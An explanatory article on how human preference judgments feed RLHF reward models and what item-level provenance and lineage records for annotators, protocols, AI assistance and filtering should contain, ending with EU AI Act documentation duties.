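# Provenance and Lineage Records for Human Preference and Feedback Data

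## How human feedback becomes a reward model

Provenance and lineage records for human feedback data document who judged a language model's outputs, under what conditions, and what happened to those judgments before they shaped the finished system. A developer first trains a model to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The resulting model writes fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks, so the developer trains it further, partly using people's judgments of its answers.

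Developers usually train an assistant on people's judgments through reinforcement learning from human feedback. A person reads two or more responses to the same prompt and decides which is better; each judgment is called a comparison. The developer uses many comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. The developer then trains the assistant to write responses that score well. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI, had them rank responses, and trained a reward model on rankings for some 33,000 prompts.

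Users of an assistant never meet those contractors and rarely see the reward model. Instead, they get the developer's account of the feedback, which says that people gave it and may add that they were experts, or that the experts had help from AI. An auditor checking this account has to start from the reward model and work back to the people.

### One comparison, from prompt to assistant

Several people and models can contribute to a single comparison. For example, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip maker NVIDIA collected a public dataset of just over 40,000 judged response pairs. The prompts came from real users' conversations with chatbots. For each prompt, two different models from a pool of 17 each wrote a response.

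NVIDIA then hired vendors, companies that recruit and manage workers and sell their judgments. Scale AI handled the general, science and coding tasks, and a company called Translated handled the multilingual ones. More than 6,400 workers from 77 countries and regions took part. Buyers and vendors normally agree on written instructions before work starts. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes these as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. The feedback protocol consists of the instructions, the interface, the order of steps and the permitted tools. NVIDIA's protocol asked each worker to rate the pair on a six-point scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), or to indicate that neither response was valid, and to justify the choice in a sentence or two. Workers could search the internet but could not use language-model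 tools.

Three to five workers judged each pair independently. Wang and colleagues dropped every pair that any worker had marked as having no valid response. For each remaining pair, they kept the three scores closest to each other, dropped the pair if those scores lay more than two points apart, and otherwise rounded their average to a whole number. If five workers give a pair the scores −2, −2, −1, 1 and 3, for example, the rule keeps the first three, whose average of −1.67 rounds to −2. The overall score then does not reflect the two workers who preferred the other response. Pairs whose average rounds to zero count as ties, which NVIDIA published but left out of reward-model training.

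Developers can also exclude a comparison from the training data for reasons that have little to do with its quality. Vendors deliver in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks for a smaller contract, and Lambert expects developers to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones, because the early batches serve partly to calibrate the work.

The surviving rows are then combined with other data. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a reward model trained on the HelpSteer3 data, subsets of votes from the public chatbot-comparison site LMArena, and "some more recently collected human preference data". The reward model is generative, meaning that it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and NVIDIA used it to train the assistant. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA reused a similar mixture from an earlier model in the family, with synthetic safety data added.

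More stages now also separate human feedback from the released weights. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA used a generative reward model to choose the best of several responses written by another company's model, and used the chosen responses as chat training data. It later trained more than ten specialised teacher models and taught the final model to match their output probabilities, a technique called distillation. It did this in two rounds, and some second-round teachers started from the model produced in the first. A worker's comparison could therefore influence the final model through a response that the worker never saw.

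### What the loss keeps

Most of what a vendor knows about a comparison disappears at the moment of training, and the mathematics shows why. Write r(x, A) for the score that the reward model gives to response A for prompt x. Under a model of paired choices that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, the probability that A beats B depends only on the gap between the scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

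Training pushes down a quantity called the loss, which for one comparison is

loss = −ln P(winner beats loser)

Suppose the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2. The gap of 1 gives A a 0.731 probability of being preferred. The loss is 0.313 if the worker chose A and 1.313 if the worker chose B, in which case training corrects the scores more strongly. If training later widens the gap in A's favour to 2, the probability rises to 0.881 and the loss on a choice of A falls to 0.127.

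This calculation uses only the prompt, the two responses and which response won. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) defines a training example as a prompt, a preferred response and an unpreferred one. NVIDIA applied the same loss to human comparisons when it built a reward model from a 72-billion-parameter language model for *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025). If a cardiologist spent ten minutes on the pair above and chose A, the loss would be 0.313. The loss and the resulting change to the reward model's weights would be the same if a hurried contractor had pasted both responses into a chatbot and copied its verdict of A.

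Training therefore works without columns for the worker, the protocol or the assistance, so a file includes them only if somebody decides to keep them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) finds that the datasets open to analysis typically hold the prompt, the responses and the label, often with a timestamp. Worker identifiers are unreliable, and time on task and records of who received which task are usually missing.

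Some developers feed a little more into the loss. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) recounts that Meta's Llama 2 team added a margin, which required a larger gap between the two responses' scores when a worker's preference was strong. The margin still carries no information about the worker. OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT also gave each response an overall quality rating and eleven yes-or-no labels on matters such as invented facts and harmful advice, but the reward model's loss uses none of these.

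The missing information can still matter. In HelpSteer3, scores from Scale AI's workers cluster around a clear preference for one response or the other, while those from Translated's workers cluster around a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors may have trained their workers differently, but the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, and the data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Researchers can investigate this difference only because the vendor for each subset was recorded.

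### Pipelines with fewer human comparisons

Human comparisons are now one source of reward among several, and each alternative changes what an auditor has to trace.

Direct preference optimisation removes the separate reward model. Ordinary reinforcement learning seeks high-scoring responses while penalising drift from a reference model, usually the assistant as it stood before this stage. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known best solution to that trade-off and rearrange it, so that the reward becomes

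r(x, y) = β ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the assistant gives response y to prompt x, π_ref is the same probability for the reference model, and β sets the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The prompt term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's, so a developer can put this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the assistant directly on the comparisons. The rows of comparison data look the same as before, but there is no reward model to examine, so an auditor needs both the assistant and the reference model.

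In other pipelines, a model judges the responses instead of a human worker. GPT-4 made the judgments in two widely used public datasets from 2023, UltraFeedback and Nectar, and later collections such as Skywork-Preference mixed human and model judgments. Wang and colleagues put GPT-4's accuracy as a judge at 86.0% on a standard test of reward models, and note its bias towards its own responses. A model name and version identify the judge for these rows, if somebody recorded them, but the auditor also needs the prompt that told the model how to judge. GPT-4 labels and human labels look alike once the rows are merged into one file.

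Rubrics break the judgment into written criteria. A language-model judge assesses a response on each criterion, and the training code combines the results into one score (*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026). If a task has a known answer, as in mathematics, or a test that code must pass, a program can check the response without a judge. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats this check as the simplest rubric, with a single criterion that a response either meets or fails. People still shape these rewards by writing the criteria or the answer key, or by choosing the model that writes them. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the training of the leading Chinese models Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, and adds that developers often document the practice only in part.

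DeepSeek has moved furthest from the InstructGPT recipe. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it dropped reward models that return only a score. For tasks without a checkable answer, the model being trained also acts as the judge, using rubric-based data, and learns to judge and answer together. DeepSeek says this approach gives good results with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". NVIDIA kept more of the older design. In one stage, Nemotron 3 Super trained on 37 datasets with checkable rewards, but a reward model built on human comparisons also supplied rewards throughout that stage and again in a separate final stage.

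A large number of human comparisons is weak evidence that people supplied most of the training signal, and a small number is no better evidence that human judgments mattered little. If a few thousand human judgments calibrate the judge that scores everything else, each one probably influences training more than a row in an old-style dataset does, and its origin deserves at least as much attention.

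### Splitting a claim into parts

Public claims about feedback tend to be broad. A reader of Anthropic's *model training notice* learns that the model generates several responses to a prompt and that human reviewers evaluate them on criteria such as quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. To check a statement of this kind, an auditor can divide it into five questions:

1. Who judged?
2. Under what protocol?
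3. With what assistance?
4. Which judgments did the developer keep?
5. Which model did those judgments train?

The identity of the worker matters because competent workers disagree. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so a different worker would have returned a different label on roughly a quarter of the comparisons. The protocol also matters because the same worker can prefer a different response under different instructions. OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A worker might therefore prefer a response that helps with a harmful request when labelling training data but reject it in the final evaluations.

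Assistance means any model output or tool that a worker saw or used while judging, whether or not the protocol allowed it. NVIDIA banned its workers from using language-model tools, but the ban doesn't prove that they all complied, since workers may use AI without disclosing it.

Even the number of judgments depends on the protocol. InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time. Ranking four responses yields 6 comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. Comparisons from the same ranking were so closely related that shuffling them together as separate examples made its reward model overfit. If every ranking covered nine responses, 200,000 comparisons could come from fewer than 5,600 rankings. In HelpSteer3, the row count is lower than the number of judgments, because each of its 40,476 rows combines three retained judgments.

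Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from, including who made a judgment, how, and with what help. Lineage is the record of how the data was later filtered, merged, relabelled and used in training. A developer can have one without the other. A vendor might hold a complete file on every worker while the developer has lost track of which rows went into which training run. Or the developer might be able to reproduce a reward model from the run's recorded inputs without knowing who made the judgments.

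### A fictional claim to audit

In this invented example, a developer announces that domain experts made 200,000 comparisons for its new reward model after reading model-written critiques, which are accounts of a response's faults or merits. One vendor supplied 400 workers, who each made 500 comparisons. Each task showed one worker a prompt, two responses and a critique. The developer filtered out 50,000 comparisons and used the remaining 150,000 to train the reward model that it ships.

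The totals add up, but every part of the claim could be false without disturbing them.

| Part of the claim | What the developer asserts | What might have happened instead |
|---|---|---|
| Who judged | 400 domain experts | Some workers lacked the expertise, or lent their accounts to others |
| Protocol | Experts read the critique before choosing | The interface showed the critique after the choice |
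| Assistance | One model-written critique per task | Workers also asked a chatbot for the answer |
| Judgments kept | 150,000 of 200,000 | The filter favoured one kind of judgment |
| Model trained | The shipped reward model | The shipped model came from a different run on different data |

The filter deserves particular suspicion because it could have removed the 50,000 missing comparisons in very different ways. The developer might have removed 125 comparisons from each expert, leaving all 400 represented, or removed all the comparisons from 100 experts, leaving 300. Or it might have removed the 50,000 comparisons in which an expert rejected the response that the critique favoured, perhaps because a quality check treated disagreement with the critique as a mistake. In that case, experts would still have made all 150,000 remaining choices, as announced, but the reward model would have learned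 the preferences of the model that wrote the critiques.

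## What the record of one judgment must contain

An auditor who wants to find out how the fictional developer's filter worked should first ask for the item-level record, a file with one entry for each judgment. Each entry needs to give who made the comparison, which response that worker chose and which one the critique favoured. If the file also marks the 50,000 discarded rows, the auditor can use a short script to find out what they had in common. A description of the dataset as a whole may give only totals.

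### What public datasets keep

Outsiders rarely see the preference data behind commercial models. Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. But public datasets show which fields people keep.

Anthropic's HH-RLHF (2022) contains crowd workers' choices between two versions of a conversation. For OpenAssistant, more than 13,500 volunteers wrote, rated and ranked messages in 35 languages (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, *OpenAssistant Conversations*, 2023). For PRISM, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people to talk with 21 language models and score the replies (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). According to *ResponseRank* (2025), each of MultiPref's 10,461 response pairs was judged by two workers with a graduate degree in the subject and two ordinary crowd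 workers. HelpSteer2 is the smaller predecessor of NVIDIA's HelpSteer3.

In the table, "no" means that the released rows have no such field, even if a paper describes the dataset as a whole.

| Field | HH-RLHF | OpenAssistant | PRISM | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymous worker ID | No | Not for rankings | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Worker background | No | Separate survey | Detailed profile | Expert or ordinary | No | Entry requirements by subset |
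| Timestamp or time spent | No | Timestamp per message | Both, per conversation | Time spent | No | No |
| Instruction version | No | No | Type of conversation | No | No | By subset |
| Model behind each response | By batch | People wrote most replies | Yes | Yes | No | No, only a pool of 17 |
| Strength of preference | No | Rank only | Score from 1 to 100 | Clear or slight | −3 to 3 | −3 to 3 |
| Rationale | No | No | Ratings of reasons, and a comment | Choices on three criteria | Short justification | Short justification |
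| Assistance used | No | No | No | No | No | No |

HH-RLHF has the least information about each judgment. Anthropic's workers marked their preferences on an eight-point scale, which Lambert notes was reduced to a binary signal for training. The public preference files contain only a chosen and a rejected conversation for each judgment.

OpenAssistant's records have gaps partly because the project merged several volunteers' rankings into one order, using a variant of Tideman's voting method, so a reader can't recover who disagreed with whom. Its information about the volunteers comes from a form that organisers advertised on the project's Discord channel. Only 270 people had answered when the paper came out, and the published results don't link answers to rankings. Kilcher and colleagues also printed the contributor guidelines as they stood at the time of writing, but said that some collection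 settings had changed during the project, so a reader can't tell which version applied to an older message.

PRISM comes closest to a full record, but some of its fields are easy to misread without the codebook. The recorded duration covers a whole conversation, not a single judgment, and one conversation lasted nearly five hours because the participant finished it in several sittings. The identifiers for the replies in a turn follow a random order instead of the order on screen, so an auditor can't use them to test whether people favoured the first reply they saw. If two replies tied for the top score, the software picked one at random and marked it as chosen. A developer who trained on the "chosen" column alone would therefore treat some random picks as human preferences. The scores are worth keeping because they show which replies tied.

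Newer releases differ as much as the older ones. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents Community Alignment, a dataset of judgments from 3,603 people in five countries. The median participant made 67 comparisons. The paper prints the instructions word for word, and they asked for personal opinions instead of adherence to an outside rubric. An auditor could check that protocol without a version number if the instructions never changed.

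The bottom row of the table is the most worrying for the fictional claim. NVIDIA banned language-model tools for HelpSteer3 but released no field showing which tools each worker used. Kilcher and colleagues concede that some OpenAssistant volunteers may have used automated techniques to enter data.

### Identity, time and strength

A pseudonymous identifier, a code that stands in for a worker's name, lets an auditor group one person's judgments without learning who the person is. The auditor can then find inconsistent workers, and removing them can change a dataset's conclusions. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) filtered out highly inconsistent workers and found that the majority's verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and that average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The remaining workers weren't necessarily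 right, since a careful person can waver on a hard question, but nobody could have run this check without identifiers.

Substitutes for worker identifiers are weak. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) treats each position in HelpSteer2's list of judgments as if it were one worker. The first three positions have higher average scores with less spread, and the next two have larger score gaps between paired responses. These differences may be enough to improve training, which is the method's purpose. They would not help an auditor find out whether 400 people or 40 made the judgments, because the first entries in two rows may come from different people.

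Timestamps are more useful when the file also has identifiers, because an auditor can use the two together to put a worker's judgments in order. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that a label can reflect the worker's state as well as the responses, for instance during long exposure to distressing material. With the judgments in order, the auditor can check whether a worker's choices drifted after an hour of such prompts.

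Time spent is a rough test of attention, and some researchers already filter on it. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) introduces a dataset of 6,858 comparisons between AI-built websites and keeps only those in which the user spent between one and ten minutes with the sites. Recording time takes almost no effort. For *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people each judged 100 items in each of two datasets while the interface logged their activity in the background. The median judgment took 48 seconds for harmlessness and 47 for helpfulness, not counting pauses of more than 30 seconds. Explaining the reasoning aloud afterwards took another four and a half to five minutes on average. Because explanations take so much longer, a developer can reasonably collect less detailed rationales, but has little reason to leave out the time spent on each judgment.

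A log can also show what a worker looked at. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded which characters each participant's cursor passed over, and for how long, on 1,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. Such a log could reveal that a worker never reached the second response. It should be interpreted leniently, though, because a sensible person may reject a rambling answer halfway through.

An auditor can use strength of preference to judge which choices an annotator would probably repeat. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants returned after three days and repeated their judgments without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, which is no better than the 72.6% agreement between different contractors who labeled data for InstructGPT, although the tasks were different. Participants repeated choices of "much better" more often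 than choices of "slightly better", so the researchers tested their models only on the stronger preferences. The sample is small, but the researchers could not have separated the two kinds of preference if the file had listed only the winning responses.

### Recording assistance

When an annotator has AI help, the record should include the exact AI output they first saw, because a yes-or-no column for AI help doesn't show how much the model contributed. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes contractors reviewing code in a form that already contained a critique from CriticGPT, OpenAI's GPT-4-based model for critiquing other models' code. The contractors often left comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often edited comments or added their own. A finished critique could therefore be nearly all the model's work or nearly all the contractor's, and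 an auditor can tell which only by comparing it with the critique the contractor first saw.

The record should also include the critic's version. To create training data, OpenAI paid contractors to insert bugs into code and asked them to check that a critic missed each bug at least once in three tries. The team replaced that critic twice, so much of the data was written to fool ChatGPT and much to fool an early CriticGPT. It then merged several months of critique data into one training set. If the rows had no version field, nobody could later work out which critic each bug was written to fool.

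A critic model's version number does not fully describe how it produced a critique. CriticGPT's final critiques came from a search over 28 candidates, with a setting that controlled their length. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones, so the same model could mislead a worker more or less often depending on that setting. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) recommends that researchers who use a language model as an annotator report the exact model and version, the prompt, the decision rules and the sampling settings. When a critic influences a human annotator, the record should include the same details and the text of the critique, since a second run may produce a different one.

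The interface has to log these facts, because workers often can't report them. When OpenAI's contractors compared critiques, they didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one. The log should also link each critique to its author, because McAleese and colleagues found that contractors usually rated their own critiques more highly than independent reviewers did.

The effect of a critique on a judgment is hard to measure. CriticGPT reviewed a large share of the ChatGPT training answers that a first contractor had called "flawless". Where it reported a problem, a contractor looked at the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of cases indicated that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate replication without critiques, second contractors rated only 6% of "flawless" answers similarly poorly. The critiques may not account for the whole difference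 of 18 percentage points. The first group contained only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, so part of the gap could come from selection. Part probably reflects real errors that the first contractor had missed, and part could be persuasion. To separate these explanations, an auditor would need to know why each answer entered the queue and how the same worker would have rated it without the critique.

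Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, come closer to isolating the effect of what workers saw. At Google DeepMind, they asked crowd workers to check the factual accuracy of individual sentences from the company's Gemini models. An AI assistant searched the web, selected evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Nine groups of workers saw different parts of this output, and a tenth group worked without the assistant. The analysis focused on 280 sentences for which the assistant's confidence score was low and its verdict was right only 60.5% of the time.

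Workers who saw only the search results and evidence scored 79.3% when the assistant's verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for unaided workers, and did about as well as unaided workers when it was wrong. Workers who also saw the reasoning and the verdict scored 86% when the verdict was right, but significantly lower than unaided workers when it was wrong. Two datasets labeled "AI-assisted" could therefore contain quite different errors.

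The effect also changed over time. By a later round, when the pool was more practised, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence display no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and the display with reasoning, verdict and confidence made workers less accurate than working alone. A record should therefore include the date and how many similar tasks the worker had already done. These sentences also had reference labels, which most preference comparisons lack. If workers trust a critique too much when choosing between two essays, an auditor has no answer key to check their choices against and must rely on the log.

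The most direct way to measure a critique's influence is to ask for a choice, show the critique and ask again. The record then holds both answers, so anyone can count the changes. But asking for a choice first changes the influence being measured. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on AI advice when they had to commit to an answer before seeing it. A developer who normally shows the critique before asking for a choice would therefore be testing a different protocol from the one they use.

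Random withholding avoids this problem. The fictional developer could write a critique for every task but hide it in a random 5%, or 10,000 of the 200,000. Suppose that experts chose the response the critique favoured in 60% of tasks with a hidden critique and in 80% of tasks with a visible one. The critiques would then have shifted a net 20% of the other 190,000 choices, or about 38,000, towards the favoured response. The method can't identify which 38,000 changed or whether the changes were improvements, but it lets the auditor estimate how much of the dataset reflects the critic's preferences.

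Interface logs don't capture a worker's use of a chatbot on their phone. The assistance field should therefore have separate values for "the interface showed nothing", "the worker reported nothing" and "nobody recorded this", instead of being left empty.

### What to record about the worker

How much an auditor needs to know about a worker depends on why the worker's judgment should count. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. A worker may extend the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to decide, supply independent evidence, or hold some authority to decide how the system should behave.

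InstructGPT's contractors mostly had the first role. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They answered contractors' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and when hiring they used a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with researchers' labels. For workers in this role, the useful facts are the instructions they received, the answers they got in the chat room, and their results on gold tasks, whose answers the developer has already settled. Age and nationality matter little. The developer has good reason to overrule a worker in this role who disagrees with it.

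A worker who supplies evidence can correct the developer, so the auditor needs grounds for trusting the worker. For a factual question, such as whether a dosage is safe, the grounds are relevant training and experience. For a question about what a community finds offensive, the auditor instead needs to know how the developer sampled the community. Coyne classes the workers in Anthropic's early work as suppliers of evidence. Anthropic let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't filter them by agreement, although it banned a few whose work was very poor. But it ran a Slack channel to discuss hard cases, which mixed the researchers' views into the workers' evidence, so an auditor would want those messages as well as the labels.

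The record must contain the most when annotators' judgments are meant to carry authority. In Coyne's account, nobody gains authority over a model just by being hired to label its outputs. A group of workers might gain some if it were a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agreed to be bound by its choices. The record would have to show how the developer drew the sample and whether anyone at the company later removed or reversed the group's decisions. PRISM partly meets the first requirement, since its British and American samples were designed to match census figures for age, gender and ethnicity, but it doesn't meet the second, because no developer promised to follow the results.

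The roles also change what common quality statistics mean. Wang and colleagues report a weighted agreement of 0.890 for HelpSteer3, where 1 would be perfect, and attribute it partly to removing outlying judgments and pairs with large disagreements. Removing them is reasonable if every pair has a correct answer that careful workers should find. If the workers were supposed to represent the public, the same procedure would delete some of the disagreement the dataset was meant to capture. The record needs to keep the discarded judgments so that an auditor can recompute the statistic with them included.

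Coyne worries most about developers who describe one role in public and use another in practice. The fictional developer's phrase "domain experts" suggests that the workers supplied evidence. But if the vendor had quietly dropped every expert who disagreed with the developer on gold tasks, the remaining experts would still have been qualified, but they would have been chosen to reproduce the developer's opinions. The announcement would then have shifted responsibility onto people who had little freedom to disagree. A list of the final 400 workers wouldn't reveal this, so the auditor also needs a record of the dismissed workers and the reason for each dismissal.

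Coyne's examples show that real projects don't fit neatly into three categories, so Coyne proposes splitting a judgment into separate dimensions and choosing a role for each. A cardiologist might supply evidence on whether a response gets a drug interaction right, while standing in for the developer on whether its tone is friendly enough. In that case the record should attach a role to each question, because an "overall preference" field would combine the two judgments.

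### Where documentation formats fit

Most of the standard formats researchers have proposed for documenting data describe a whole dataset. *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues first circulated in 2018, is a list of questions about why a dataset exists, what it contains, how people collected and cleaned it, and who maintains it. CrowdWorkSheets, from Mark Díaz and colleagues in 2022, focuses on crowdsourced labels, with questions about how the requester framed the task, chose the workers and the platform, and analysed disagreement. In both, the answers are prose for a person to read.

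Croissant, which the industry consortium MLCommons launched in 2024, is a machine-readable format for describing a dataset's files and columns. Its responsible-AI extension has fields for the annotation protocol, the platform, the number of annotations per item, the annotators' demographics and any machine annotation tools. A search engine or an auditor's script can read these fields across thousands of datasets. Croissant can also declare that a dataset has a text column called "worker_id", but the identifiers themselves are stored in the data, and Croissant can't supply them if the developer never collected them.

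Dataset-level documentation would still be an improvement. *Who Annotates in NLP?*, an audit of papers from major language-technology venues between 2018 and 2025, finds that authors still often leave out annotators' pay, demographics and training, how disagreements were handled, and the level of agreement. A developer who published all of these would document more than much of the research literature does, but still couldn't answer the question about the filter.

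PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, works at any level of detail. It describes history in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is something with a fixed form, such as a response or a critique. An activity is something that happens over time, such as judging. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. Named relations connect them, recording, for example, that an activity used an entity or that one agent acted on behalf of another.

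### One comparison from the fictional dataset

The fields discussed so far make up an item-level schema. The middle column gives their values for one invented comparison, number 81442, in which an expert chose between two answers to a medical question.

| Field | Entry | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | w-217, a pseudonym | Whether 400 people took part |
| Credentials | Cardiologist; vendor checked licence on 2 March | Whether "expert" fits this task |
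| Selection | Passed 18 of 20 gold tasks | Whether hiring rewarded agreement with the developer |
| Instructions | Version 4 | Which protocol applied |
| Responses | Exact texts, source models, positions on screen | Whether workers favoured one side |
| Judgment | A slightly better, with a two-sentence reason | How firm the choice was |
| Time | 8 minutes 30 seconds; worker's 312th task | Haste, fatigue and practice |
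| Critic | Version 3.1, prompt 2, sampling settings | Which model could have influenced the choice |
| Critique | Exact text; favours A | Whether the filter removed disagreement |
| Earlier choice | Protocol did not ask for one | Whether the judgment changed |
| Other assistance | Worker reported none | What the interface could not log |
| Outcome | Kept, under filter rule 7 | Why this row survived |

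A PROV record adds the links between these items. In simplified notation, with the date left out of the times, the main part reads:

```
entity(critique-88, [favours="A"])
entity(comparison-81442, [winner="A", strength="slight"])
activity(critiquing-88, 09:58:02, 09:58:09)
activity(judging-81442, 14:03:10, 14:11:40)
agent(critic-3.1)
agent(worker-217)
agent(vendor-1)

wasAssociatedWith(critiquing-88, critic-3.1, critic-prompt-2)
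wasGeneratedBy(critique-88, critiquing-88, 09:58:09)

used(judging-81442, response-A, 14:03:10)
used(judging-81442, response-B, 14:03:10)
used(judging-81442, critique-88, 14:05:31)
wasAssociatedWith(judging-81442, worker-217, instructions-v4)
actedOnBehalfOf(worker-217, vendor-1, judging-81442)
wasGeneratedBy(comparison-81442, judging-81442, 14:11:40)
```

The critic and the worker are both agents here, but each has its own activity. The critic wrote critique 88 under one prompt, and the worker made the comparison under version 4 of the instructions. A flat file with a single "annotator" column would either omit one of them or combine both in one field.

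A script can use the times to test the developer's statement about the protocol. In this row, the expert opened the critique at 14:05:31 and made the choice at 14:11:40, so the critique was on screen before the choice, as the developer announced. If the expert had opened it at 14:12, the statement would be false for this comparison. The auditor can run the same test on the other 199,999 comparisons.

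## What developers must document and what they disclose

An auditor can run that test only if the developer kept a record of the time, the critique and the choice for every comparison. The European Union now requires most companies that put general-purpose AI models on its market to document how people labelled their training data, but a short description meets the requirement.

The AI Act of 2024 created the duty, and a Code of Practice turns the Act's general wording into specific steps. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025). The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and penalties apply from 2 August 2026. Companies can sign the Code or show in some other way that they comply with the Act. When the Index came out in December 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and the business-software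 company Writer had signed in full. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed.

The Code's transparency chapter is the part that matters for feedback data. The policy database AGORA dates the chapter to 10 July 2025 (*General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, 2025). AGORA's copy includes a caution that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

### Three hundred words about annotation

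Signatories must record at least the information listed in the Code's *Model Documentation Form*. Most information about feedback goes in the field "How data was obtained and selected", where the developer describes the "methods and resources used to annotate data". The developer also explains there how it chose its training, testing and validation data, which models it used to make synthetic data, and how it acquired the rights to third-party data. The recommended length for the whole field is 300 words, so a developer with many data sources might spend only a sentence or two on annotation.

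Other fields relate to feedback less directly. In the table, "regulators" means the EU's AI Office and national authorities, and "business customers" means companies that build products on the model.

| Field | What it covers | Recommended length | Intended readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining and selecting data | Annotation methods and resources, among other things | 300 words | Regulators |
| Training process | Stages of training and what the model is optimised for | 400 words | Regulators |
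| Data curation | Cleaning and other processing, in general terms | 300 words | Regulators and business customers |
| Data provenance | Tick-boxes for six kinds of source | None | Regulators and business customers |
| Number of data points | Size of the training data | A rounded number | Regulators |
| Identifiable biases | Methods for dealing with bias in the data | 200 words | Regulators |
| Model authenticity | A hash of the model (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes) or the address of the service, where available | None | Regulators |

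In the Form's sample answer for the training process, the model is "post-trained on a dataset of human preferences for 10 epochs", meaning 10 passes through the data. A regulator reading this answer would know how many times the developer used the preferences but not how many people expressed them or who those people were.

The fictional developer could fill in the annotation field with: "One vendor supplied 400 domain experts, who made 200,000 comparisons after reading model-written critiques. We removed 50,000 comparisons during quality control." This is probably better than many real answers, since it gives numbers and mentions the critiques. But the developer could write the same thing if quality control had removed every expert who disagreed with the critic. The answer in the curation field can be just as vague, because the field requires only a general description.

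The size field is even less informative. The Form's example is a training set of 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If the developer's 150,000 remaining comparisons contained 1,000 tokens each, they would total 150 million tokens, or one part in 100,000 of that set. The AI Office receives the size to at least two significant figures and national authorities to at least one, so the entry could be the same if the developer had used no human comparisons.

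The tick-boxes cover web crawling, public datasets, private datasets from third parties, user data, synthetic data and data collected by other means. There is no separate box for judgments a developer commissions from paid workers. A business customer sees the ticks but not the annotation field, so it may be unable to tell whether a "private dataset" contains experts' comparisons or licensed news articles.

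The Form also describes the model that is put on the market, which is usually an assistant, while the reward model often stays inside the company. The sample answer treats human preferences as part of the assistant's training, which suggests that developers should mention them, but the Form has no field for naming the reward model or linking it to a dataset. A developer who releases a reward model on its own might not need the Form, since a model that only scores responses may not count as general-purpose. Models under free and open-source licences can also be exempt if they meet the Act's conditions and don't pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

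The Code could be more useful for companies that adapt someone else's model. A company that changes a model enough to become the provider of the new version has to document only its own changes. If those changes are a round of preference training, the feedback would be the main thing it has to describe, rather than a small part of a description covering trillions of tokens.

### Who can see the documentation, and what developers must keep

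The Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* page shows that most of this documentation is private. Signatories must publish contact details for requests, but the Code only encourages them to consider publishing the documentation.

The AI Office must request information before seeing it, stating a legal basis and a purpose, and can ask only for items strictly necessary for its work. National authorities have to go through the AI Office. Everyone who receives the information must keep it secure and protect trade secrets. Business customers get the fields meant for them without having to ask, and can request further information they need to understand the model's abilities and limits or to meet their own legal duties. The developer should normally reply within 14 days. A company building a medical product might argue that it needs to know whether doctors judged the model's medical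 answers, though the developer could still withhold confidential business information.

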